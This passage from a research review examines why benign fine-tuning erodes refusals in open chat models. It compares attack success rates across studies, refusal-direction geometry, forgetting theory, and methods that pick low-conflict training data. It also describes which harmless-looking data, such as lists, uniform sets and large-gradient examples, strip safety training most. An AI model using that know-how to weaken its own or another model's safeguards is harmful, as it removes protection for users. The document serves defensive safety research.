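A stronger penalty lowered ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much more than it lowered the utility score. ASR was 41% with no penalty (λ = 0), 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5, while the utility scores were 0.781, 0.772 and 0.749. The method also worked when the training data was harmless. After training on medical questions, ASR on three benchmarks was between 33% and 38% with LoRA and between 4% and 5.2% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the medical questions was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard.

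The first comparison is cleaner because only the penalty changed. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so forbidding movement in four random directions would hardly restrict the edits, and the benefit must come from the choice of directions. Movement in the refusal directions therefore seems to cause a large part of the erosion, at least when training edits activations. But someone who holds the forgetting view would expect the same result, because elastic weight consolidation, a general method for reducing forgetting, also works by penalizing changes to what earlier tasks depend on.

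The results also fit poorly with the routing account. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri examined five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24, and found that the cone drifted most in layer 16, in the middle of the network. Guo and colleagues found the strongest sign of damage in the last layer and argue that the internal representation survives. The training data may explain the difference, since harmful examples could damage the representation itself and harmless ones only its route to the output. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of data with the same measurements.

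### Keeping the refusal direction does not make a model safe

If erosion comes from damage to the refusal direction, the direction's position could serve as a measure of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this in the experiments with three benign tasks in a row. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried two methods that used the same 500 safety examples. Supervised replay trained the model on the example answers, and logit distillation trained it to reproduce the original model's token scores on those examples.

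They extracted the refusal direction again after each task and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and measured what share of its refusals disappeared. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | ASR | Share of refusals lost when the model's own direction is removed |
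|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | none (refusals rose) |
| Mistral-7B, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
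| Llama-3-8B, logit distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |

On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but ASR was 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% after replay. Distillation hardly moved the direction, but the model still answered almost half of the harmful requests. On Llama, replay rotated the direction further than ordinary fine-tuning did but left a far lower ASR. The amount of rotation therefore doesn't indicate how safe the model is. This also makes the drift in the RefusalGuard experiments harder to interpret, because a model can move away from its original refusal structure and become safer.

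Keeping the direction goes with keeping the model's original behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. The original Mistral already complied with 52.1% of the requests and distillation kept it close to that, so the result for distillation does not show that preserving the direction is useless. On Llama, which was safer to begin with, distillation preserved both the direction and a low ASR.

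The last column is also a problem for theories that locate refusal in one direction. After supervised replay, Llama refused every harmful prompt, and removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar gap in a single task order, where removing the direction eliminated 15% of refusals after replay and 59% after distillation. The new refusals must depend largely on something else, perhaps another direction, a different layer or a more distributed pattern. The test cannot distinguish between these because it used only 60 prompts and one fixed layer per model. Even in the original models, removing the direction did not produce the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues reported, so the extracted direction may have been incomplete from the start.

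### Is a concentrated behaviour simply easier to forget?

Someone who holds the forgetting view can accept most of these findings. If refusal depends on unusually few directions and lies unusually close to the output, ordinary interference would make a model forget it sooner than other things, without any separate mechanism.

The mathematics in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* supports this reply. The theory divides alignment into separate "skills", each defined only by a set of prompts and ideal answers. Medical accuracy is one of its examples alongside refusal, and nothing in the proofs is specific to safety. The paper sets out to explain why some skills are susceptible to catastrophic forgetting when general capabilities survive. Guo and colleagues also link the losses after 5,000 benign examples to ordinary forgetting, because general knowledge declined as well. They use the routing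 account mainly for the early collapse.

However, concentration alone does not make a behaviour easier to forget. In the formula for a random update, the expected damage depends only on the total curvature divided by the number of weights, so a total curvature of 1,000 gives the same expected damage whether it lies in one direction or is spread over a million. Concentration increases the damage when updates favour the steep directions and reduces it when they avoid them. The reply therefore needs evidence that training on recipes or maths problems moves a model along its refusal directions more than a random update would.

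In ordinary continual-learning tasks, updates for a new task have been found to fall on the steep directions of the old one far more often than chance. If the same holds for refusal and for harmless behaviours with equally concentrated curvature, the ordinary theory of forgetting could explain how fast a model loses refusal by where refusal sits in the network. Refusal would need a separate explanation if benign updates hit its steep directions much more often than those of the matched behaviours. This could happen if refusing competes with answering for control of the first words of a reply, since almost any instruction dataset trains a model to answer.

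## Is safety lost faster than other abilities?

If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, a model should lose refusal about as fast as it loses comparable skills. Guo and colleagues found that refusal was lost much faster than two other skills. But those skills were not very comparable to refusal, and the size of the losses depends heavily on the training settings.

### Refusal, science and news

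Guo and colleagues gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra training in one of three skills: refusing harmful requests (about 10,000 examples), answering science questions (the SciQ dataset) or answering questions about news articles (MUSE-News). They then fully fine-tuned each copy on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Skill and model | Before extra training | After extra training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
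|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama | 93.8 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 92.7 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

(The refusal score is 100 minus the attack success rate, or ASR, so higher is better in every row. The science score is accuracy, and the news score measures overlap with a reference answer.)

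On Llama, refusal fell by 59.6 points, science by 13.5 and news by 6.4. The contrast was even greater on Qwen.

However, the extra training taught Llama almost nothing about science. Llama answered 92.6% of the questions correctly before the training, and its score fell slightly afterward. Its knowledge of science presumably comes mostly from pre-training, which repeats the same facts many times, while its refusals come largely from post-training. This difference could make the two fade at different rates, whether or not safety is special.

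Only Qwen's news score rose by much: it gained 7.3 points from the extra training, and 5.8 of those points remained after the Alpaca examples. Newly taught safety lasted less well. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, extra safety training raised the share of safe replies from 44.8% to 90.5%, and 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. This is the best evidence in the study that refusal fades faster than other things a model has just learned, but it depends on a single news score, and Guo and colleagues do not say how many news examples Qwen was trained on.

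The damage to Llama's general abilities seems too large to call mild, as they do. The ordinary instruct model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Since guessing would give 25%, the model lost about a third of its above-chance performance after 100 examples and over 90% after 5,000.

Even so, nearly all of Llama's loss of refusals came in the first 25 weight updates, before most of its fall in MMLU score. Its ASR was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. ASR may understate the later damage, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge probably writes worse harmful answers. Qwen is a clearer case of selective loss. After 100 examples, its ASR had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score had fallen only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

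### Why the scores do not compare point for point

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token refuses whenever refusing openings score higher than compliant ones. Fine-tuning can therefore shrink this gap, the refusal margin, a long way before the model answers a request it used to refuse.

A multiple-choice answer also has a threshold, because the model picks whichever option scores highest. But science questions range from trivial to very hard, so the margins by which the model gets them right probably vary widely, and accuracy falls gradually as the model gets worse. The margins for refusing harmful requests may be more uniform, especially after training on 10,000 similar refusals, so many refusals could fail at about the same time.

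Suppose the refusal margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the science margins average 4 with a standard deviation of 3, and both are normally distributed. The model then refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 91% of science questions correctly. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by the same amount, 3, the refusal rate falls 82 points to 16%, while science accuracy falls 28 points to 63%.

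These numbers are invented, so they show only that a gap like the one Guo and colleagues found need not mean that refusal was damaged more. The scales also have different floors, since a model that has forgotten all its science still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, while its refusal rate can fall to zero. It would be better to compare the margins for both skills, but Guo and colleagues report the margin only for refusals.

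### A toy model in which refusal lasted longer

The unreviewed 2026 essay that defends the forgetting view reports the opposite order in a toy model. Its author trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated task, in three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary skill fell below 90% by step 20 in every run. Refusal collapsed only at steps 210, 300 and 2,000.

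The collapse came at very different times in the three runs, but the refusal margin shrank smoothly in all of them, halving every 40 to 150 steps. In a control where the new task used a separate vocabulary, two of the three models were still refusing at the end, but the margin had shrunk by about 36%. So a model's tendency to refuse can weaken well before the number of refusals drops.

This is weak evidence about real chat models because the network was tiny and had a single hand-coded refusal behaviour. When the new training began, the gradient for the ordinary skill was also about 300 times as large as the gradient for refusal, which suggests that the network had learned refusal much more thoroughly. The author attributes the order in which the behaviours were lost to how deeply the network had learned each one, not to what they were. The experiment does show that refusal need not be lost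 first.

### How much of the loss comes from training settings

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported loss comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off between safety and the new task. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches combined into each update and the number of epochs. Lower learning rates and larger batches helped the model keep refusing harmful requests, and extra epochs made up for the slower learning.

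The best settings cut ASR after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%. They also raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following marked out of 10, from 4.46 to 4.89, so the lower ASR was not due to the model learning less. On Alpaca, better settings cut ASR from 18.5% to 8.1% but slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. The choice of data also mattered, since fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, left ASR at 0%.

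The test behind these ASR figures counts a reply as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer could pass. But GPT-4o, which rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, also gave the better-tuned Dolly model a lower average, 1.34 versus 1.59.

Careful settings reduced the problem but did not remove it everywhere. After training on Dolly, they cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 63.5% to 13.3% on a Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% on a Phi model, both with about 3 billion parameters. On a harder set of jailbreak prompts, Llama's ASR fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

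Kim and colleagues then tried keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning. After each update, they computed

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

where θ is the current weights, θ_avg is the average and η controls how much of the old average remains. The aim is to smooth the path of the weights and keep them near the original model. ASR fell to 2.7% after Dolly and 3.1% after Alpaca, without any safety data. MT-Bench scores were 4.33 and 5.38, compared with 4.46 and 4.98 for ordinary fine-tuning.

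It is unclear why this worked so well. With η = 0.25, which Kim and colleagues report as the best trade-off, the average lags the current weights by only about a third of an update, so the formula should produce almost the same model as ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps their implementation pulled the weights back towards the original model more strongly than the formula implies.

The gentler methods also led to higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. After training on Dolly, Llama scored 32.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 37.2 with the best settings and 49.4 with the moving average. Qwen scored 32.5, 42.6 and 65.6. We would expect this if ordinary fine-tuning damages old abilities in general, but without the original models' scores we cannot tell whether refusal or factual accuracy declined more.

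Another of their experiments suggests that refusal is more fragile. When they added random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where the utility score was still declining slowly. The experiment involved no new data, so competition from new data cannot explain this. The forgetting view can explain it if the safety loss has more total curvature than the loss on ordinary tasks, since the expected damage from a random change depends on that total. But the threshold problem applies here too.

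These results suggest that rough training may have affected the comparison with science and news. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, which Kim and colleagues give as an example of a rate high enough to make a model diverge early in training. The collapse in Llama's MMLU score also suggests rough training. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead, 100 Alpaca examples left the ordinary Llama model with an MMLU score of 68.2% and an ASR of 2.4%, so it had lost hardly anything.

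Even with gentler training, Llama lost more of its safety than its general knowledge. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, its MMLU score was still 65.3%, but its ASR had reached 44.8%. Qwen's ASR was only 9.1%. Harsh settings explain much of the speed of the collapse and most of the damage to general knowledge, but not why Llama lost so many refusals while keeping nearly all its knowledge.

### How noisy the measurements are

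Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested the models on 440 harmful requests after every epoch. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

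Guo and colleagues got different results from the same model when they repeated the test with some randomness in its replies. The results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, as we would expect if fine-tuning leaves many refusals close to the threshold. This variation is too small to explain a 60-point rise in ASR. But Guo and colleagues averaged over only two seeds, so gaps of less than 10 points between their models or datasets may be noise.

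Fraser and colleagues also had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those. It lost much less safety than when trained on the datasets' original answers, and after one epoch on its own Dolly answers it was safer than at the start. Fine-tuning therefore does little harm by itself, and the damage seems to come from content or formats that are new to the model. The forgetting view predicts this, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes the weights less.

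Fraser and colleagues call both open models instruction-tuned, but the names they give belong to the pre-trained versions, which may have had little safety training to lose. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards. If so, we can learn little from this result about fine-tuning itself.

### Teaching a matched skill

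A fair test would use equal numbers of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to refer plumbing questions to a plumber. Researchers would train the model until the two behaviours had similar margins, fine-tune it on data that involved neither behaviour, and track both margins across several seeds and learning rates.

It would help to add a third behaviour that does not withhold an answer, such as giving the Latin name of any bird the user mentions. If the model lost all three behaviours at the same rate, the likely cause would be that it had learned them late and from little data. If it lost refusals and plumbing referrals but kept the Latin names, the vulnerable behaviour would be declining to answer in general. The result would favour an explanation specific to safety only if the model lost refusals of harmful requests faster than both of the other behaviours.

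Nobody appears to have published this full test, but some studies come close. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models from three families trained under one protocol to refuse both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. When safety training came first, the models still refused harmful requests at a high rate after the second stage, though their general ability declined. Because the second stage also taught refusal, the result is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary data. Fine-tuning these models on a benign task and measuring both kinds of refusal would provide much of the missing comparison.

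Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found that benign fine-tuning can weaken a kind of refusal that has nothing to do with harm. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers, the model became much less willing to admit that a question had no answer. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and classifiers trained before the fine-tuning still worked after it. Guo and colleagues describe much the same pattern for harmful requests, where the internal signal survives while the behaviour fades. Shi and colleagues measured honesty and performance on the new task, not responses to harmful requests, so their results do not show which kind of refusal fades faster.

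Research on fingerprinting suggests the opposite. Developers fingerprint a model by teaching it to give a set answer to a secret prompt, so that they can recognise copies. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) taught up to 24,576 prompt-answer pairs to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and report that the fingerprints persist after further training on Alpaca. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the fingerprinted models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints through three epochs on Alpaca or on medical conversations. However, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), which covered 11 models, found that short triggers were easier to erase than longer ones.

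So a model does not automatically forget whatever it learned last. Fingerprints should be easier to retain than refusal, however, because each depends on one particular prompt that customers' data are unlikely to contain, and their designers choose them for durability. Refusal has to work for harmful requests of every kind. Refusing a request and admitting that a question has no answer also both conflict with answering, which Alpaca and HotpotQA train a model to do. On this limited evidence, the vulnerable behavior seems more likely to be declining to answer in general than safety in particular.

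## Which fine-tuning data erodes safety: similarity and gradient conflict

Some harmless datasets damage refusals far more than others. If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, research on forgetting should help predict which datasets do the most damage. In that research, forgetting depends on how similar the new task is to the old one, but it does not always increase with similarity.

### Task similarity and forgetting

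Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one set of categories and then on another. A network that had first learned to tell two kinds of vehicle apart forgot less if the second task also involved vehicles than if it involved animals. But a network that had first learned a mixture of animals and vehicles forgot more about the categories that resembled the new ones.

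They explained both results by how the network represents the images internally. A network trained only on vehicles hasn't learned to distinguish them from animals, so its representations of the two partly overlap. A network that has learned to separate animals from vehicles represents them more distinctly, so new training on one does less harm to its performance on the other. Forgetting was worst when the network's representations of the old and new tasks were moderately similar.

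*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) found the same pattern in a mathematical model. A small "student" network learned to imitate one "teacher" network and then a second. It forgot the most when the two teachers relied on moderately similar features of the input. Forgetting also depended on how similarly the teachers turned those features into outputs.

A much simpler model shows why outputs matter. Let a and b be two inputs, written as vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, and let the model's output on any input x be w·x. The model has learned to output 1 on a, with w = a. We now train it on b until its output there is y. This adds (y − c)b to the weights, so the output on a changes by

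c(y − c)

If the new task calls for the same output as the old one (y = 1), the change is zero when c = 0, because the two inputs share nothing, and when c = 1, because there is nothing new to learn. It is largest, at 0.25, when c = 0.5. But if the new task calls for the opposite output (y = −1), the size of the change is c(1 + c), which grows with similarity, reaching 0.75 when c = 0.5 and 2 when c = 1.

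Refusal looks more like the second case. Safety data mostly pair requests with refusals, while a customer's fine-tuning data pair requests with answers. We expect the model to lose more refusals when its internal representations of the customer's requests are more similar to those of harmful requests.

### Similarity to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this by keeping the fine-tuning task the same and varying the safety data. They trained the base versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of harmful prompts. From a pool of about 7,700 refusals, they used 1,000 or 5,000 that were most similar to the later task, least similar to it, or chosen at random. They measured similarity as the cosine between the model's internal states at the last token of each answer.

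They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on summaries of chat conversations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for models trained on the most similar, random and least similar safety examples, in that order.

| Model and number of safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | 7.0%, 6.7%, 6.7% | 44.7%, 41.3%, 39.7% | 39.0%, 36.7%, 35.7% |
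| 7B, 1,000 | 21.7%, 21.7%, 21.3% | 48.3%, 56.3%, 45.3% | 55.0%, 48.7%, 47.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 16.7%, 11.3%, 10.3% | 52.8%, 53.3%, 48.7% | 80.3%, 76.3%, 70.0% |
| 13B, 1,000 | 30.0%, 28.7%, 24.7% | 56.0%, 59.3%, 50.3% | 85.7%, 80.0%, 77.0% |

In all eight comparisons, the model with the least similar safety data ended up safer than the model with the most similar, by 3.0 to 10.3 percentage points. The 7B results are easier to interpret because those models were about equally safe before fine-tuning. The 13B models trained on similar data started out 5 to 6 points less safe. Subtracting that initial difference leaves an average gap of only about 1.4 points, an approximate figure because the starting values are averages over subsets chosen for four different tasks.

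On Alpaca, the random safety data did worst in three of the four comparisons. Random examples are intermediate in similarity, so this could be the effect that Ramasesh and colleagues found. But two of the three gaps were only 0.5 and 3.3 points, and the pattern did not appear with the summaries.

The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model had an attack success rate of 32.3% if it had previously trained on the whole pool of refusals, 41.3% if it had trained on 5,000 random ones, and 56.3% if it had trained on 1,000. A model trained on none of them ended at 55.3%, so fine-tuning on Alpaca had removed all the benefit of the 1,000 random examples.

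### Comparing one dataset with another

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that similarity is a poor guide to which tasks will damage safety, and cites earlier work by Hsiung and colleagues in support. This claim is compatible with the result above because it is about differences between tasks, whereas Hsiung and colleagues showed that the choice of safety data makes a modest difference for a given task. Their finding doesn't imply that similarity can rank different tasks, which also vary in other ways, such as size, format and length of answer.

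The table above gives a reason to doubt the similarity explanation. With 5,000 random safety examples, Alpaca did more damage than summaries to the 7B model (41.3% against 36.7%) but much less to the 13B model (53.3% against 76.3%). The datasets were the same in both cases, so similarity could explain the reversal only if the two models represented them very differently.

A similar reversal appears in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, which used Gemini-2.5-Flash to rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 random school maths problems raised the average rating of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct from 1.24 to 3.42, while 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 2.92. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Alpaca did more damage, raising the rating from 1.11 to 1.76, while the maths problems raised it to only 1.38. The damage depends on the model as well as the data, so a method based only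 on the fine-tuning data would miss this reversal.

The paper's overlap score therefore also uses information about the model. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning makes to one block of weights, written as a single long vector. A random projection P shrinks it to 4,096 numbers, and F is the Fisher matrix computed on 100 safe answers in the same reduced space. The overlap score is

overlap = (PΔW)ᵀ F (PΔW)

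Apart from the projection and a factor of ½, this is the curvature term from the formula for forgetting, so a higher score should mean more damage to safety.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for openly harmful data, risky financial advice and bad medical advice than for chat summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths problems. But it did not clearly separate the benign datasets from the Alpaca examples that most resembled harmful data, even though fine-tuning on 100 of those examples raised the harmfulness rating to 3.68 on Qwen and 3.70 on Llama. A good score would have been most useful here, because these examples look harmless, whereas a careful reader could recognise bad medical advice. The paper suggests that the projection may have added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too varied.

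The score also failed to track harmfulness when the models were fine-tuned with LoRA. The paper suggests this is because LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning less relevant. LoRA also produced two exceptions to the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness. Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.10 after fine-tuning on either chat summaries or maths problems, no higher than before.

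The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires ΔW, which exists only after fine-tuning. The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a high score could just mean that they moved further. Showing that direction matters would require the score to predict harmfulness better than distance alone does.

### Similarity to harmful data

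The idea of gradient conflict became prominent through He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your "Safe" Data?* They ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, using either the model's internal states or its gradients. For gradients, the measure was the cosine

cos(gᵢ, g_h) = (gᵢ · g_h) / (|gᵢ| |g_h|)

where gᵢ is the gradient for a harmless example and g_h the average gradient for the harmful ones. If this is positive, a small update that makes the model better at the harmless example also makes it better at complying with harmful requests. Such an update would normally raise the safety loss, because compliance and refusal compete for the same opening words.

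Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples that ranked highly, and with fewer than 20% after training on 100 random examples. The high-ranking examples were often lists or maths questions, possibly because harmful answers are often written as step-by-step instructions. The resemblance may therefore lie more in format than in content.

How closely the fine-tuning examples resemble one another also matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compared this with resemblance to harmful data, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data led to an ASR of 40.7%, while using 100 that closely resembled one another led to 56.3%. On Dolly, the figures were 52.3% and 68.7%. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to such a narrow set.

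The formula for forgetting offers a more specific explanation. If N gradients all have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the length of their sum is

√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

If 100 gradients of equal length are unrelated (ρ = 0), their sum is 10 times as long as one of them. If their average cosine similarity ρ is 0.25, the sum is about 51 times as long. A uniform dataset could therefore push the weights about five times as far in one direction, and because damage grows with the square of the distance, it could do about 25 times as much harm. Examples with similar internal states don't necessarily have similar gradients, so we would need to measure ρ to confirm this.

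### Choosing the examples with the least conflict

If conflict with safety training causes the erosion, fine-tuning on harmless examples that conflict little with that training should leave refusals mostly intact. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ranking Alpaca examples in two ways and fine-tuning on the 100 at the bottom of each ranking. The first ranking, following He and colleagues, used the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the gradient of harmful data.

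The second ranking comes from *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and is meant to find outliers in harmless data. It scores each example by its self-influence, which is how much one update on the example would improve the model's performance on it. For a small update, this is proportional to the squared length of the example's gradient. The score is also corrected for the length of the answer. In experiments covering seven models, Guan, Hu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on 100 high-scoring examples severely damaged safety. Guo and colleagues describe both rankings as measures of conflict, but the second mostly reflects the size of the gradient and doesn't measure whether it opposes safety.

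The table shows ASR after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 6.2% for the ordinary chat model and 0% for the two versions with extra safety training.

| Version of Llama | 100 random examples | 100 least similar to harmful data | 100 with the lowest outlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 added safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 added safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

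Choosing the examples least similar to harmful data reduced the damage in all three versions, by 29 points in the clearest case. But these examples still caused about two-thirds of the increase in ASR that random examples caused in the first two versions, and about 86% in the third. Under the second ranking, the version with the most safety training did worse with the bottom-ranked examples than with random ones, but the 7-point gap is small enough to be noise.

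These results support Guo and colleagues' view that conflict makes the collapse more severe. Their claim that collapse can happen without conflict is plausible but harder to establish, because the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples have less conflict than the rest but may still have some. If nearly every Alpaca example overlaps a little with harmful data, even the bottom 100 would push the model towards compliance. Reporting the cosines would settle this.

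The training settings may also have hidden some of the effect of conflict. In He and colleagues' experiment, random examples did little damage, so the choice of examples could make a large difference. Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and even random examples pushed ASR above 60%. By contrast, 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA had left the ordinary chat model's refusals intact. Repeating the low-conflict test under intermediate settings would show more clearly how much of the damage depends on conflict.

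### Why a cosine near zero does not mean safety

While developing SafeGrad, a method that removes the part of an update that opposes safety training, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between gradients from fine-tuning data and gradients from safety data. They reportedly found a cosine close to zero when the fine-tuning data was benign. However, a zero cosine does not mean that the new data does not affect refusals.

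However, almost any two random directions in a very large model have a cosine near zero. With n weights, its typical size is 1/√n, or about 0.00001 in a model with 8 billion weights. A measured cosine of 0.01 would look like zero on a chart but would be roughly 900 times the typical size for random directions. It could also cause a lot of damage. If the weights move a distance of 5, and the cosine between that movement and a direction with a curvature of 1,000 is 0.01, they move 0.05 in that direction and the damage is ½ × 1,000 × 0.05² = 1.25.

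The safety gradient is also a poor guide to which directions are sensitive. After safety training, the gradient is small and mostly reflects the few prompts the model has not fully learned. Suppose the safety loss has a curvature of 100 in two orthogonal directions, and the remaining gradient points along the first. An update of 0.1 along the second has a cosine of zero with that gradient but still raises the safety loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5.

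A cosine measured at the start of training may also change as the weights move, as in the second-order drift that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes. Averages can hide conflict, because some batches may push against refusal while others push towards it. It would be better to track the loss on a fixed set of refusals during fine-tuning, or to measure how much of the accumulated weight change lies in the steep directions.

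### The size of the gradient

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, propose a predictor that needs no harmful or safety data at all. They measure the length of each example's gradient before fine-tuning:

Gᵢ = |∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

where L is the ordinary loss on prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ. A large value means that the example would pull hard on the weights, but the measure says nothing about the direction.

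Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly. Qwen's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median. Llama's rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, in the same order. The models trained on the large-gradient examples also lost their refusals more easily when the researchers added random changes to the weights.

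In a longer experiment, the models learned four tasks in a row with LoRA: Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives ASR averaged over the four stages and three random seeds. Each selection used about 20% of the data.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Near-median gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
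| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The fairest comparison is with the random selection, because training on all the data also means many more updates. The order is the same for all three models, although ASR varied widely between stages, especially on Llama. Choosing the smallest gradients preserved the most safety but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing near-median ones, so some of the protection probably comes from learning less.

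Bach and colleagues describe the examples with large gradients as mainly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the brief answers in the data clash with a chat model's wordy style. The ranking by He and colleagues often picked out lists instead. The two findings suggest that no particular format is responsible for the loss of safety. Short answers may do damage because they are far from what the model would have written, while lists may do damage because they resemble harmful instructions.

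Bach and colleagues interpret their result as support for elasticity. After training on examples with large gradients, Qwen's predictions had a divergence of 0.14 from the base model's, compared with 0.18 after training on examples with near-median gradients. For Llama, the figures were 0.51 and 0.68. So the more damaging examples left both models closer to their pre-trained behaviour. But the comparison omits the original chat models' divergence from their base models, so it does not show how far either model moved back towards its base model. The Llama model also remained much closer to its chat version, with a divergence of 0.14, than to its base version.

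The evidence on gradient direction is weaker. Bach and colleagues looked for a pull back towards the base model by comparing gradients with the difference between the base and chat models' weights, using only the 1,000 weights that post-training had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for near-median ones. In part of Llama's last layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. The researchers found no difference between large and near-median gradients in the middle layers of either model.

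Large gradients might do damage just because they produce large updates. Bach and colleagues argue against this explanation because clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, lowered Qwen's ASR in the four-task experiment only from 36.7% to 31.2%. But they used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If clipping shrinks most gradients by a similar factor, AdamW largely cancels the effect, so this test cannot rule out the explanation.

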